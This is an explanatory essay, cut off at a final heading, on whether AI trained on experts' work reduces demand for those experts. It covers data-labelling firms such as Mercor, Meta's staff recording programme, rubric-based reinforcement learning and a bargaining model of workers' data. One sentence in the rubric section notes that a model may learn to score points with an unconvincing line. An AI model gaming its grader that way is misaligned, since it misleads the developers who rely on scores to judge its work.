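# Does automating expert work reduce demand for the experts whose work trained the AI?

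## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI systems that draft contracts or write software learned much of that work from professionals. AI companies trained them on text and code that professionals had published, and more recently on recordings of people at their desks and on examples that experts write for pay. Economists have only lately begun to measure whether employers then need fewer of those professionals.

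Mercor's *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)* is a standing job listing from a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies. A lawyer who applies submits a CV, spends about 20 minutes in an interview with an AI, and then waits for a project in her field. She might draft a motion (a written request to a court) from a set of facts, along with the reference answer used to judge a model's attempt at the same motion. Projects have offered $100 to $150 an hour. She works as an independent contractor, and a project can end early.

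She would be one of 30,000 contractors, whom the company pays a total of more than $4 million a day, Lora Kelley reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or roughly one hour at the rate for legal work, so for the average contractor this looks more like a side income than a replacement for a salary.

In the short run the lawyer probably gains. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a similar platform. In law, medicine, engineering and finance, they earned more per hour on this work than in their main job, though the premium varied a good deal within each field. But these professionals chose to take the work, and the hourly rate doesn't show how many hours were available. The gain may also not last. Longreads' pick of the journalist Josh Dzieza's reporting on data workers describes a bleak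 prospect, in which any one gig lasts only until machines can mimic the skill, while people take years to acquire a new one.

Her colleagues who never signed up get no fee, yet a firm that buys the finished model can use it for their work as readily as for hers. According to LawFuel's *Lawyers Are Training AI to Do the Work They Used to Hate* (2026), legal AI companies try to attract associates (the junior lawyers at a firm) by promising an escape from all-nighters and tedious document review. That review is also a large part of what firms hire beginners to do, so software that takes it over could spare associates the tedium but leave next year's law graduates with fewer job openings.

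### Authors, recorded employees and expert trainers

A data supplier is anyone whose work was used to train an AI system, whether or not they knew about it. Suppliers differ in what they agreed to and what they received in return.

Authors are the largest group. Writers, artists and programmers put work on the web for their own purposes, and AI developers later collected it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) counts this as "data labor", a term for activities that leave digital records someone can use to generate capital. The paper also describes how models could improve using workers' input while the workers lose economic value. This argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much value anyone has lost.

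Recorded employees supply data by doing their ordinary jobs on a computer that their employer monitors. In April 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) described Meta's plan to capture the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its US staff, along with some screenshots. A memo told employees that they could help just by doing their daily work. Meta was also preparing to cut as much as a fifth of its workforce, but the recordings could not have had much to do with the first layoffs, which were due in May, only weeks after the announcement.

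Later events weaken the link further. Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme, some because they feared the data would help build their replacements. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data. By September Meta had not explained whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

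Expert trainers are professionals whom a company pays, usually by contract, to write examples or rubrics or to grade answers. The lawyer in the Mercor pool is one. According to Rutgers, the leading AI laboratories have largely moved on from scraping the internet and buying simple labels, and now buy complex demonstrations of white-collar work. Robert Wolfe of Rutgers and Aayushi Dangol studied how five of the firms that sell such data talk about expertise, using posts on X by the firms and their chief executives and 29 podcasts from the second half of 2025. They found that the firms described a precarious future for expert workers, closer to existing gig work than to a profession. This is evidence about what the sellers expect, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate what their product can replace.

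The groups partly overlap. Roytburg also relays a report that OpenAI, through the training-data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. The contractors are paid, but former colleagues who worked on the same files also become suppliers, without pay and probably without knowing it.

### Tasks, occupations and two ways of using AI

A task is one activity that produces some output, such as summarising a witness's testimony. An occupation is the bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does. *A Task-Based Theory of Occupations* models an economy that divides tasks among a few types of worker, where tasks differ in how much cognitive and manual skill they need. The tasks assigned to each type make up its occupation. The boundaries between occupations therefore depend on who does what best, and they can move when a machine becomes good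 at some of the tasks.

Automation is AI use that does a task in place of a worker. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) defines it similarly for technology in general, as change that lets capital replace labour in tasks. Complementary use is AI use that makes workers more productive at tasks they still do. Management writers often call this augmentation, which *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as people working closely with AI on a task. A review of the economic theory by Restrepo and his co-authors (2025) distinguishes both from the creation of new tasks, because each affects the demand for labour differently.

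In practice, automation can be hard to separate from changes that give workers new tasks or make them more productive. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described agents that would "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review. This would automate the tasks that the agents take over, but directing and reviewing are partly new tasks for the employee, who may get more done in a day than before.

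Whether AI automates a task or complements the expert doing it does not by itself determine whether demand for the occupation falls or rises. Much also depends on how buyers respond. Suppose a lawyer uses AI as a complement, still writing each brief herself but in five hours instead of ten. If clients want the same number of briefs, firms need half the lawyer hours. If lower prices lead clients to order three times as many, firms need 50% more lawyer hours than before.

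### Knowledge that experts can and cannot write down

Codified knowledge, such as the deadline for filing an appeal, is written down where people can learn it. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced litigator, for example, may sense that an argument will go badly in a particular court before she can say why.

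Machine learning weakens the protection that Polanyi's point once seemed to offer experts. If nobody can write down the valuable part of a job, nobody can program it, but a model can learn a pattern from many examples without anyone stating the rule. Meta wanted recordings for this reason. The company told staff that its models were strong at research and coding but lacked basic habits such as choosing from a dropdown menu, which hardly anyone would think to describe. In its listing, Mercor seeks much more valuable knowledge. Among other things, it asks lawyers to flag answers in which a model states the law correctly but would still lose, given the court, the standard of review or the facts.

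*The Paradox of Professional Input* (2025) argues that experts who work with AI turn their implicit knowledge into explicit form, and by doing so may speed up the automation of their own expertise. This is only a possibility, since the paper is a perspective piece and its argument depends on how much of an expert's judgement can be captured in examples and checklists. If most of it can, the expert has sold the scarce part of her skill. If only the routine part can, she has sold what was already common, and her remaining judgement could become worth more. Some of the knowledge workers surveyed for *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) doubted that AI systems could judge context at all.

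### Lost jobs, lower pay and fewer openings

Displacement here means a fall in employers' demand for workers in an occupation, whether employers dismiss workers or leave openings unfilled. Economists often use the word more narrowly to mean a machine taking over tasks, which can happen without the occupation losing workers.

A fall in demand for experts can mean lost jobs, lower pay, or fewer openings for newcomers. These need not happen together. For example, everyone in a profession could keep their job but earn less, or the profession could shrink while those who remain do very well. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as remove some jobs, and that it is very hard to know which occupations will gain or lose.

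Newcomers' losses are the easiest to miss, because an occupation can shrink without any dismissals. Suppose a city has 1,000 lawyers, and 8 percent leave each year to retire or change careers. Firms keep the number steady by hiring 80 graduates a year. Then they buy an AI system, dismiss nobody, and cut hiring to 30 graduates a year.

| Year | Lawyers at start | Leave | Graduates hired | Lawyers at end |
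|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 30 | 950 |
| 2 | 950 | 76 | 30 | 904 |
| 3 | 904 | 72 | 30 | 862 |
| 4 | 862 | 69 | 30 | 823 |
| 5 | 823 | 66 | 30 | 787 |

After five years the occupation is 21 percent smaller, though no one has been laid off. Firms have hired 150 graduates instead of 400. The other 250 went into something else or are still looking, and they don't appear in any record as lawyers who lost a job. If people leave at the same rate at every age, there are 659 lawyers with more than five years' experience, the same number as there would have been without the AI system. The whole loss is among lawyers with less experience, whose number falls from 341 to 128.

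Average pay is misleading in this city as well. If the less experienced lawyers earn $100,000 and the others $200,000, and neither figure changes, the average still rises from about $166,000 to about $184,000 because the less experienced make up a smaller share of the total. Someone who looked only at layoffs and average pay would conclude that AI had been good for lawyers.

The missing beginners also matter later, because today's beginners will be the experts of the 2040s. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* argues that much of the present gain from AI comes from people who developed their judgement before it, and that fewer people are coming up behind them.

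### Why this is harder than asking whether AI costs jobs

To find out whether AI reduces employment, a researcher has to make a difficult comparison between actual employment and what it would have been without AI. Answering the title question also requires linking the data a group supplied to later demand for that same group. AI can hurt people who supplied no data, as when a firm replaces its receptionists with a chatbot trained on web text, and demand can rise for experts who supplied a great deal. A company can also collect data and lay off workers without one causing the other, as seems to have happened at Meta.

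The answer may also differ between one expert and her profession. If the lawyer turns down the project, Mercor can invite others, and the model will probably learn much the same from them. She loses the fee and does little to protect her job. Lawyers as a group might have much more to lose or to bargain with. Most graduates who miss out on openings have supplied no training work, so demand for "the experts whose work trained the AI", taken literally, could stay steady while their successors find fewer jobs.

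Suppliers' expectations also affect the outcome, because people who expect to lose by sharing their expertise may withhold it. In an online survey experiment with US full-time workers, Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found that people withheld expertise once they knew that recordings of their work could train AI to replicate it. Participants in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* expected sharing knowledge with AI to weaken their influence as experts more than sharing it with human colleagues would. They also expected less control over how AI would interpret that knowledge than over how colleagues would. The difference in expected control was about half a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from almost zero to more than one standard deviation.

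Supplying training data lowers demand for the experts who supply it only if several things happen in turn. Their knowledge must first be put into a form a developer can train a model on, such as text, recordings or rubrics (checklists of what a good answer must contain). The developer either agrees a price with the suppliers or takes the data free, and each supplier's bargaining position depends on what others have already handed over. The trained model must become good at tasks the suppliers do for a living. Employers must then put it to work, which researchers try to predict or track with exposure scores, estimates of how much of an occupation's work a language model could speed up or already affects. The cheaper work must leave employers wanting fewer people in the occupation, which depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Employers must then act on this by dismissing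 people, paying them less or hiring fewer beginners. If they hire fewer beginners, there will eventually be fewer experts whose work can train the next model.

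## How expert work becomes training data

Published work, recordings of people at their jobs and commissioned work capture different parts of what an expert can do, and developers turn each into training data in a different way.

### Published work

Collection starts with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and download the text. Engineers remove duplicates and junk, then split the rest into fragments, each a word or part of one. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model processes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragment the author wrote slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Legal knowledge helps predict how a legal memo continues, so the weights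 come to encode some of it.

Pre-training suits professions that publish what they write. Judges publish reasoned decisions. Programmers post code with its change history and their arguments about the changes, which comes close to showing how they work. But most professional work never reaches the web. A litigator keeps her drafts confidential, and the brief she files doesn't show which arguments she dropped or why. Pre-training therefore gives a model a lot of codified knowledge but little knowledge of how experts do their work.

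*Human Labor Behind AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes AI labs as approaching a "data wall" after using up much of the good material they could scrape.

### Recordings of people at work

Recording people as they work captures the steps between receiving a task and finishing it, which make up much of what published work leaves out. When an accountant enters an invoice, for example, recording software saves a picture of her screen, logs that she opened a menu, saves the next picture, and logs what she typed. Each picture, paired with the action that followed it, is one training example. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to choose the action a person would probably take next. An agent, a model that operates software itself, can then work step by step until the invoice is in the ledger. Recorded calls work similarly, with the caller's words in place of the screen.

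The raw data shows what the accountant clicked but not why, and it includes her mistakes, bank details and messages to friends.

Meta's recording of its own staff, called the Model Capability Initiative, ran into privacy problems within weeks. Employees worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, Business Standard reports, and an engineer later found collected data, including private conversations, open to colleagues. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that in June Meta let staff pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Meta began recording on 21 April and suspended it on 22 June, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

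Meta said at the outset that the recordings were only for training, but it is still unclear whether any model was trained on them. Token Runner made no claim either way because the press reports it reviewed contradict each other on this.

The kind of skill Meta wanted to capture also affects who loses work. Every office worker can choose from a dropdown menu, but an agent has to learn this before it can do anyone's job inside real software. If agents trained this way later take over bookkeeping, bookkeepers will lose work even though the data came from Meta's engineers.

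Developers also want finished company documents, and it is less clear whose knowledge is being sold in those cases. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that employees own the knowledge in their heads. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* points out that some of Mercor's listings also come close to asking for the company's data. One was for a start-up's technology chief or co-founder who could authorise access to a large body of working code, and Mercor said a few had accepted.

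An employer can also keep a worker's know-how without a recording programme. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use "expertise capture" for a process with three parts. A worker contributes judgement, corrections or examples while using an AI assistant. The contribution persists in a usable form, such as a stored prompt, a log or a model's weights. The organisation controls the result after the worker stops taking part.

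Their running example is a customer-support worker who rejects the assistant's draft reply and writes her own, granting the customer an approved hardship exception. The system logs both versions. A quality team approves hers as a model answer, and the software indexes it so the assistant can look it up in similar cases. At this stage, the company can still find and delete her contribution. Next, engineers pair the rejected draft with her reply, as examples of a worse and a better answer, and use such pairs to tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They can remove the whole adapter but not her part of it. Once a successor assistant has absorbed the adapter, deleting her original reply may change nothing.

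If she resigns, she keeps her skill but loses the assistant she helped to shape, while the company keeps an assistant that handles hardship cases partly as she would. That probably makes it easier for the company to replace her or to leave her job unfilled. But Ekelhart and colleagues offer a framework and don't measure whether firms that capture more expertise hire fewer people. They also grant that workers develop their judgement with the help of the employer's money, clients and other staff, so neither side can claim all of it. They want systems to record who contributed what when the contribution is stored, because nobody can reconstruct this once it is in the model's weights.

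### One commissioned task, from prompt to training

A developer that pays experts can ask for exactly the knowledge its model lacks. Suppose a lab wants a model that is better at motions, and the lawyer in Mercor's pool takes the project. (The case below is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

The lawyer begins by writing a prompt. A customer is suing a company over a breach of contract that occurred on 3 March 2019. The law allows six years to sue, and the customer filed on 10 May 2025, but the two sides had agreed to pause the six-year period for 30 days. The model must draft the company's motion to dismiss the case as too late. Labs sometimes accept only tasks that the current model fails, which workers call "stumpers", so she tests the prompt on that model. It gives the six-year deadline correctly but ignores the pause, which the customer's lawyer could easily raise in reply.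 She then writes her own version of the motion, called the "golden" answer.

Then she writes the rubric, breaking her sense of a good motion into weighted items that someone else can mark as met or missed. "Argues persuasively" would be too vague to mark. The first two columns below are her rubric, and the others show the points that four attempts by the model might earn.

| Rubric item | Points | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
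|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date on which the six years ended | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows that the claim is late even with the 30-day pause | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites only real cases that bind this court | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks the court for the right order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

People may grade some of the attempts, but training needs so many grades that a second language model usually does most of the grading, item by item.

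The scores feed into reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the better attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the size of each adjustment depends on how far the attempt's score is from the average. The average here is 5, so the adjustments are proportional to +1 for A, +3 for B and −2 each for C and D. Training raises the probability of answers like B most because only B dealt with the pause, even though it cited a case from the wrong court. After many rounds of training, with many rubrics by other lawyers, the model should start looking for agreements that stop the clock, even in motions nobody has written a rubric for. One reason labs buy so many rubrics is that lessons vary in how far they carry over to new cases.

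The rubric doesn't capture anything the lawyer couldn't phrase as an item, such as the tone a particular judge likes. A model may also learn to earn the four points with a single unconvincing sentence about the pause, and an expert then has to notice the problem and write a stricter item.

### Why code needed fewer rubrics

A computer can do much of the grading of software. It runs the program through tests that check whether the output is right, and it can do this for thousands of attempts without human help. Programmers had already published many such tests with their code, so AI developers got part of the grading for free.

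Few professions other than software engineering have a quick, repeatable way to check work. A judge's ruling on a motion takes months and depends on much besides the drafting, and nobody can run an advertising campaign ten thousand times to see which slogan sells. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, describes how this held back AI developers. They had been training chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, which made them good at sounding clever but left them too unreliable for much real work outside software engineering. AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for judging work in other fields.

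Experts also produce training data other than rubrics. Some write out their reasoning step by step, in the style of a model's chain of thought. Mercor also assembles teams of bankers or consultants for what it calls world-building, in which they play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. Other teams use these documents to write harder tasks.

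Experts build tests for models in much the same way. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic professional tasks, experts wrote tasks based on their own work experience. They needed at least four years in their occupation (the average was 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Developers can use low test scores in a field to decide which experts to hire next.

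### What the work pays and how long it lasts

Typical AI trainers earn $20 to $200 an hour, according to the television programme 60 Minutes, which Token Runner cites. Token Runner also collected rates for several kinds of work.

| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Legal projects at Mercor | $100–150 | Mercor's listing |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | Token Runner |
| Machine-learning experts at Mercor | $70–120 | Token Runner |
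| Average of 223 Mercor listings, December 2025 | $74 | *Human Labor Behind AI* |
| Rating Google's AI answers, hired directly | $28–32 | Token Runner |
| Rating Google's AI answers, through a contractor | $18–22 | Token Runner |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

The rates in listings probably overstate what people earn. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, the demands rose, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Monitoring software tracked their work to the second, and time it classed as unproductive could be deducted from their pay. Some switched it off and worked unpaid to meet their targets. One retail expert's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half. Someone who is paid for three and a half hours at $74 an hour but takes six earns about $43 an hour.

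Projects are also short and end without notice. A former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya had worked on her first project for two days when Mercor paused it. The company cancelled it a few days later. About 5,000 people were tagging videos on the Meta project when Mercor ended it in November 2025, though managers had said it would run to the end of the year. Mercor then invited them to do the same job under a new name for 24 percent less pay. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that this is project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. In three class actions filed within six months, plaintiffs argue that Mercor controls its contractors so closely that the law should treat them as employees.

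Some of the stopping and starting would happen even with good management. When a lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry, it orders a batch of data from chemists. The chemists then wait while the lab trains on the batch to see whether it helped. Next the lab may ask for only organic chemists, or switch to biology.

Longreads describes the work in Dzieza's feature as low-paying and exploitative, but Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. People with a grievance may be more likely to talk to a reporter, while the micro1 professionals who reported higher hourly earnings were still on a platform. Both accounts could be accurate, since work can pay well by the hour and still provide an unreliable income.

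### How large the market is

Dzieza's article and Lora Kelley's more recent one both report that 30,000 people work through Mercor, but Dzieza, citing the company, specifies that this is the number working each week. Kelley reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day. That comes to about $28 million a week, or about $930 for each person working that week. At the average listed rate of $74 an hour, each person would be working between 12 and 13 hours a week.

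The headcount may be out of date. Advisor Perspectives already reported around 30,000 contractors in February 2026, and Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle* put the daily payout that spring at more than $2 million, half the later amount. Either the average contractor's earnings doubled within months or, more likely, the number of contractors has grown and nobody has published the new figure.

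Mercor's accounts support the payout figures. The Information obtained a financial document, which 茄子 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which works out at $2.3 million a day. June's revenue, annualised, was $2 billion, or about $3.7 million a day for contractors. A daily payout above $4 million later in the summer fits that trend.

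In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, and wrote that more than five million experts in its network were "getting paid" to train models. Five million people sharing $4 million a day would get 80 cents each. The five million must be mostly people who have signed up, or who worked at some point, so the figure is a poor guide to how many have work now.

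Mercor's $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year, which at $74 an hour pays for 20 million hours of work, or roughly 10,000 full-time jobs. If large, badly paid projects make up much of the total, the true average rate is lower and the number of jobs higher, perhaps 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about four million jobs for lawyers, accountants and software developers in the United States. Mercor's 10,000 would be a quarter of one percent of that, and its contractors also come from many other fields and countries.

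Investors valued Mercor's competitor Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025, more than Mercor is worth now. Another competitor, Scale AI, says that more than 700,000 graduates are available through its platform. Turing, Handshake AI, micro1 and Alignerr sell similar data. Nobody has published a total for the industry. If it were ten times Mercor's size, it would provide the equivalent of 100,000 full-time jobs, or 2.5 percent of the jobs in those three occupations. Losing that share of jobs to AI would cancel the gain. According to Token Runner, the economist Daron Acemoglu told 60 Minutes that the trainers are few compared with the people whom automation will replace. The number of people replaced is a forecast, though, which employment data will have to test.

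The individuals don't match up well either. Several of Dzieza's interviewees turned to training work after AI had taken their previous work, among them a television writer whose show had started drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Their own rubrics can't have caused the loss, because they lost the work before they supplied any commissioned data. If any training data did, it was what writers had published earlier. For this group, training work partly replaces the lost work but is less secure. It does less for beginners, at least at the expert end, where buyers want the kind of experience *GDPval* required.

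### Whether the need for expert trainers will last

Foody told Advisor Perspectives that he plans to increase Mercor's contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders would mean three million people, comparable to the large professions. Mercor's forecasts for investors are more modest. According to 茄子, the company expects to end 2026 with revenue at an annual rate of $2.8 billion, 40 percent above June's. It also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter to 56 percent in 2030. Contractors could then get at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 now, and revenue would have to grow by half to keep their total pay from falling.

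Part of that change could come from software that checks agents' work automatically. In July Mercor bought Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Deeptune's staff had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise. A computer can check whether an agent using one of these copies posted an invoice to the right account, just as it checks whether code passes a test. The developer then needs experts to design the exercise but not to grade each attempt. Labs also have models judge other models' answers. Both methods work best where checking is easier than doing. A program can check whether a cited case exists more easily than whether a legal argument would persuade a sceptical judge.

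Work in a field can also run out as the model improves. Dzieza describes a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had steady rubric work for a year, until the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he raised. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to about one, the project closed, and after five months he had found nothing else. Elon Musk's company xAI similarly dismissed at least 500 tutors, most of them generalists, in September 2025, and said in the same email that it would hire more specialists.

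Many fields are still largely untouched. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* sorts public AI tests by the occupations they cover. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Coverage is good in computing (29 of 36 occupations) and poor in health care (12 of 89) and teaching (9 of 62). Mercor profits from the impression that much work remains, and the map leaves out the private data that labs have already bought. Many of the uncovered occupations are also largely physical work. Even so, demand for experts' training work has probably not yet peaked in most professions.

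After the peak, demand for this work depends on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date. A lawyer who drafts motions gets paid for every motion, but a lab needs to teach a model each kind of motion only once and then keep the training material current. If lawyers produce 200 kinds of document and each kind takes 1,000 rubrics, at five hours a rubric, the work would take a million hours, or 500 lawyers working full time for a year. If a tenth of the material goes out of date each year as statutes and court rules change, updating it would employ 50. These are guesses, and competing labs would each commission their own rubrics. But even if the guesses were a hundred times too low, the updates would employ only 5,000 lawyers, in a profession with more than 800,000 jobs in the United States.

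The best argument for lasting demand is that much professional knowledge is specific to particular organizations. In his November announcement, Foody distinguishes how a task gets done from how a particular company does it, under its own policies and standards, and says that an agent that lacks either kind of knowledge will fail in practice. Experts might one day finish writing general rubrics for contracts, but every insurer and hospital would still need someone to say what a good answer is there. Mercor expects its business to shift toward this company-specific work. Model developers supplied about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it forecasts that they will supply less than a third in 2030.

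That would still not make the work secure. According to Rutgers, Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol sorted podcast remarks by the heads of data firms into those about AI expertise, human expertise and institutional expertise. The last is close to what Foody now wants to sell. Wolfe asks what a country should do to prepare for a world in which "expertise is divorced from the expert". The study raises questions for policymakers but makes no forecast.

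Some of the local work may never reach a data firm. A company can have its own staff correct its AI assistants as they use them, as Ekelhart and colleagues describe. Those employees would teach the AI in the same way as the lawyer in Mercor's pool, but as part of their ordinary job and usually without a separate fee. How long a company needs them to do this depends on how often its policies change and how serious an uncaught mistake would be.

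## How one expert's data affects other experts' pay

When a support worker corrects her employer's AI assistant, the improved assistant can also handle her colleagues' cases. The firm then depends a little less on each of them and can offer them less pay, even those who never corrected anything. Cullen and colleagues, who also found that people withhold expertise, modeled this effect. In their model, an expert who refuses to share gains very little, and the right to sell her own data may not help her much either.

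### A model with one firm and two years

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, which can be thought of as years. At the start of each year, the firm bargains with each worker separately over her wage. Each worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use, and produces less if she holds some back. The firm records the first year's work and trains an AI on it. In the second year, a post with no expert in it still produces something, because the AI does the work or helps an unskilled person do it.

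The firm can't write a contract that lists the knowledge a worker must reveal, because it doesn't know what she knows. It also can't promise her a second-year wage.

Bargaining gives each worker a fixed share, γ, of what the firm gains by employing her. If she can produce θ and an empty post produces nothing, she earns γ × θ. Once the AI can produce α in the empty post, her second-year wage falls to γ × (θ − α). If the AI can produce more than she can, her wage is zero. The model sets pay in her next-best job at zero, so a zero wage means that she earns no more than she would there.

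### A worked example with two bookkeepers

Suppose Ana and Ben are bookkeepers who each produce 9 a year and get half the gain from a deal. An AI trained on one bookkeeper's records would produce 8 in a vacant job, and one trained on both bookkeepers' records would produce 10. The second set of records adds only 2 because Ana and Ben know mostly the same things. The table applies the model's formulas to their second year.

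| Arrangement | Ana's pay | Ben's pay | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Firm owns the records, both share everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Firm owns the records, Ana holds everything back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Each owns their records, both sell | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Each owns their records, but either set alone gives an AI of 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| They own the records jointly | 5 | 5 | 10 |

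If Ana and Ben don't know what the recordings are for, they work normally in the first year, and the firm gets an AI better than either of them. Their pay would fall even if they were still better than the AI. If each produced 12, their pay would drop from 6 to 1, even though the AI would do no bookkeeping.

If they do know, each has a reason to hold back, but little to gain from doing so alone. If Ana hides all her records and Ben hides none, the AI still reaches 8. They each earn 0.5, even though only Ana went to the trouble of hiding anything. If Ben's records alone were enough for the AI to reach 10, hiding hers would not change anyone's pay.

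Ana also loses less by sharing once Ben has shared. Sharing lowers her later pay by 4 (from 4.5 to 0.5) if he holds back, but by only 0.5 if he shares. Even a slight inconvenience in hiding what she knows could then make her share. Cullen and colleagues prove that this holds generally when workers' data are substitutes, meaning that each person's data adds less when the firm has more from others.

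Workers could protect themselves by holding back together, but the firm would lose output in the first year. In the extreme case where workers lose nothing by holding back, they all contribute nothing, and both they and the firm end up worse off than without AI. The firm would then do better to commit to not training on their work.

Individual ownership removes the reason to hide, since workers can now sell their records. Ana's bargaining position is still weak, because if her talks with the firm fail, it loses her and her records but keeps Ben and his. Her post would then produce 8 instead of 10, and Ben's would fall from 10 to his own output of 9. A deal with her is worth 3 to the firm, and she gets half of that, 1.5. If she and Ben were perfect substitutes, a deal with her would be worth nothing. For three or more identical workers in that position, Cullen and colleagues prove that individual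 ownership leaves everyone worse off than having no AI, even if workers have all the bargaining power. With only two workers, the firm has a reason to pay extra in the first year for a second source.

Under joint ownership, the firm would have no staff and no records if talks failed, so the bargaining covers the whole 20, and Ana and Ben get half. They earn more than they would without AI because they share in the extra output.

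The model keeps both bookkeepers employed throughout, so it is mainly a theory of pay. Cullen and colleagues assume that the firm fills a post even where the AI is better than the bookkeepers and the firm gains nothing by hiring. A real employer with payroll costs probably wouldn't, so the zeros in the table are better read as lost jobs or unfilled openings.

Joint ownership's good result also depends on some generous assumptions. One is that Ana and Ben agree on how to split the money. In a real union, the best performers' records might be worth far more than everyone else's, so a split could be harder to agree on. Another is that the firm can't use the records in the second year without a deal. As the earlier example of the support worker showed, one person's contribution is hard to remove from a trained model, so a union would need the right to stop the firm from using the model itself.

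### What workers said they would do

The survey experiment tested whether workers respond as the model assumes. In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a paid survey website. Each worker watched one of two captioned animations, assigned at random and about two minutes long. Both described AI that deals with customers, files expense reports and makes slides, but only one explained that employers can train such systems on recordings of staff doing these tasks.

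| Share unwilling to | Saw the video without training | Saw the video about training |
|---|---|---|
| Document their work in detail | 10% | 14% |
| Accept additional monitoring | 20% | 24% |
| Give a recorded demonstration | 12% | 15% |

The difference for recorded demonstrations could be chance. Averaged over five such measures, unwillingness rose by about a third, from 13 to 17 percent.

Because respondents were randomly assigned to videos, the information itself probably caused the difference. But respondents risked nothing by saying no in a survey, so their answers can't show how many would refuse a real manager who decides on their promotion. Nor can the answers show whether respondents would still be thinking about the video a month later. Some may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

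Cullen and colleagues therefore also asked about work the participants were really doing, which was answering surveys. When asked whether they would let their answers train an AI that imitates survey-takers, 95 percent agreed after the neutral video and 92 percent after the video about training. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a 100-minute follow-up to train such an AI. Those who had seen the neutral video wanted $49 on average, but only $37 if they had been reminded that the researchers could use someone else's data instead. The difference fits the model, in which people who know they are replaceable ask for less. Those who had seen the video about training asked for more, with or without the reminder, but too few people took part to rule out chance.

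A later version of the study, from March 2026, offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41 percent of those who saw the video about training turned it down, compared with 25 percent of the others. This is better evidence than stated intentions, but it still concerns a side job with no supervisor, and refusing cost only $10.

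In the 2025 experiment, the group that had seen the video about training also rated three policies. The most popular was individual ownership of work data, the policy that leaves Ana and Ben with 1.5 each instead of 5. About 70 percent favoured it according to the paper's text, although its chart shows 64 percent. Collective ownership and a ban on training with work data each had 46 percent support. People could support more than one policy, so the figures don't show which one they would choose.

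Policymakers could make the same choice without meaning to. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) lists intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions. If each worker could sell those rights separately, the protection might earn them little.

### Paying creators can cost them their customers

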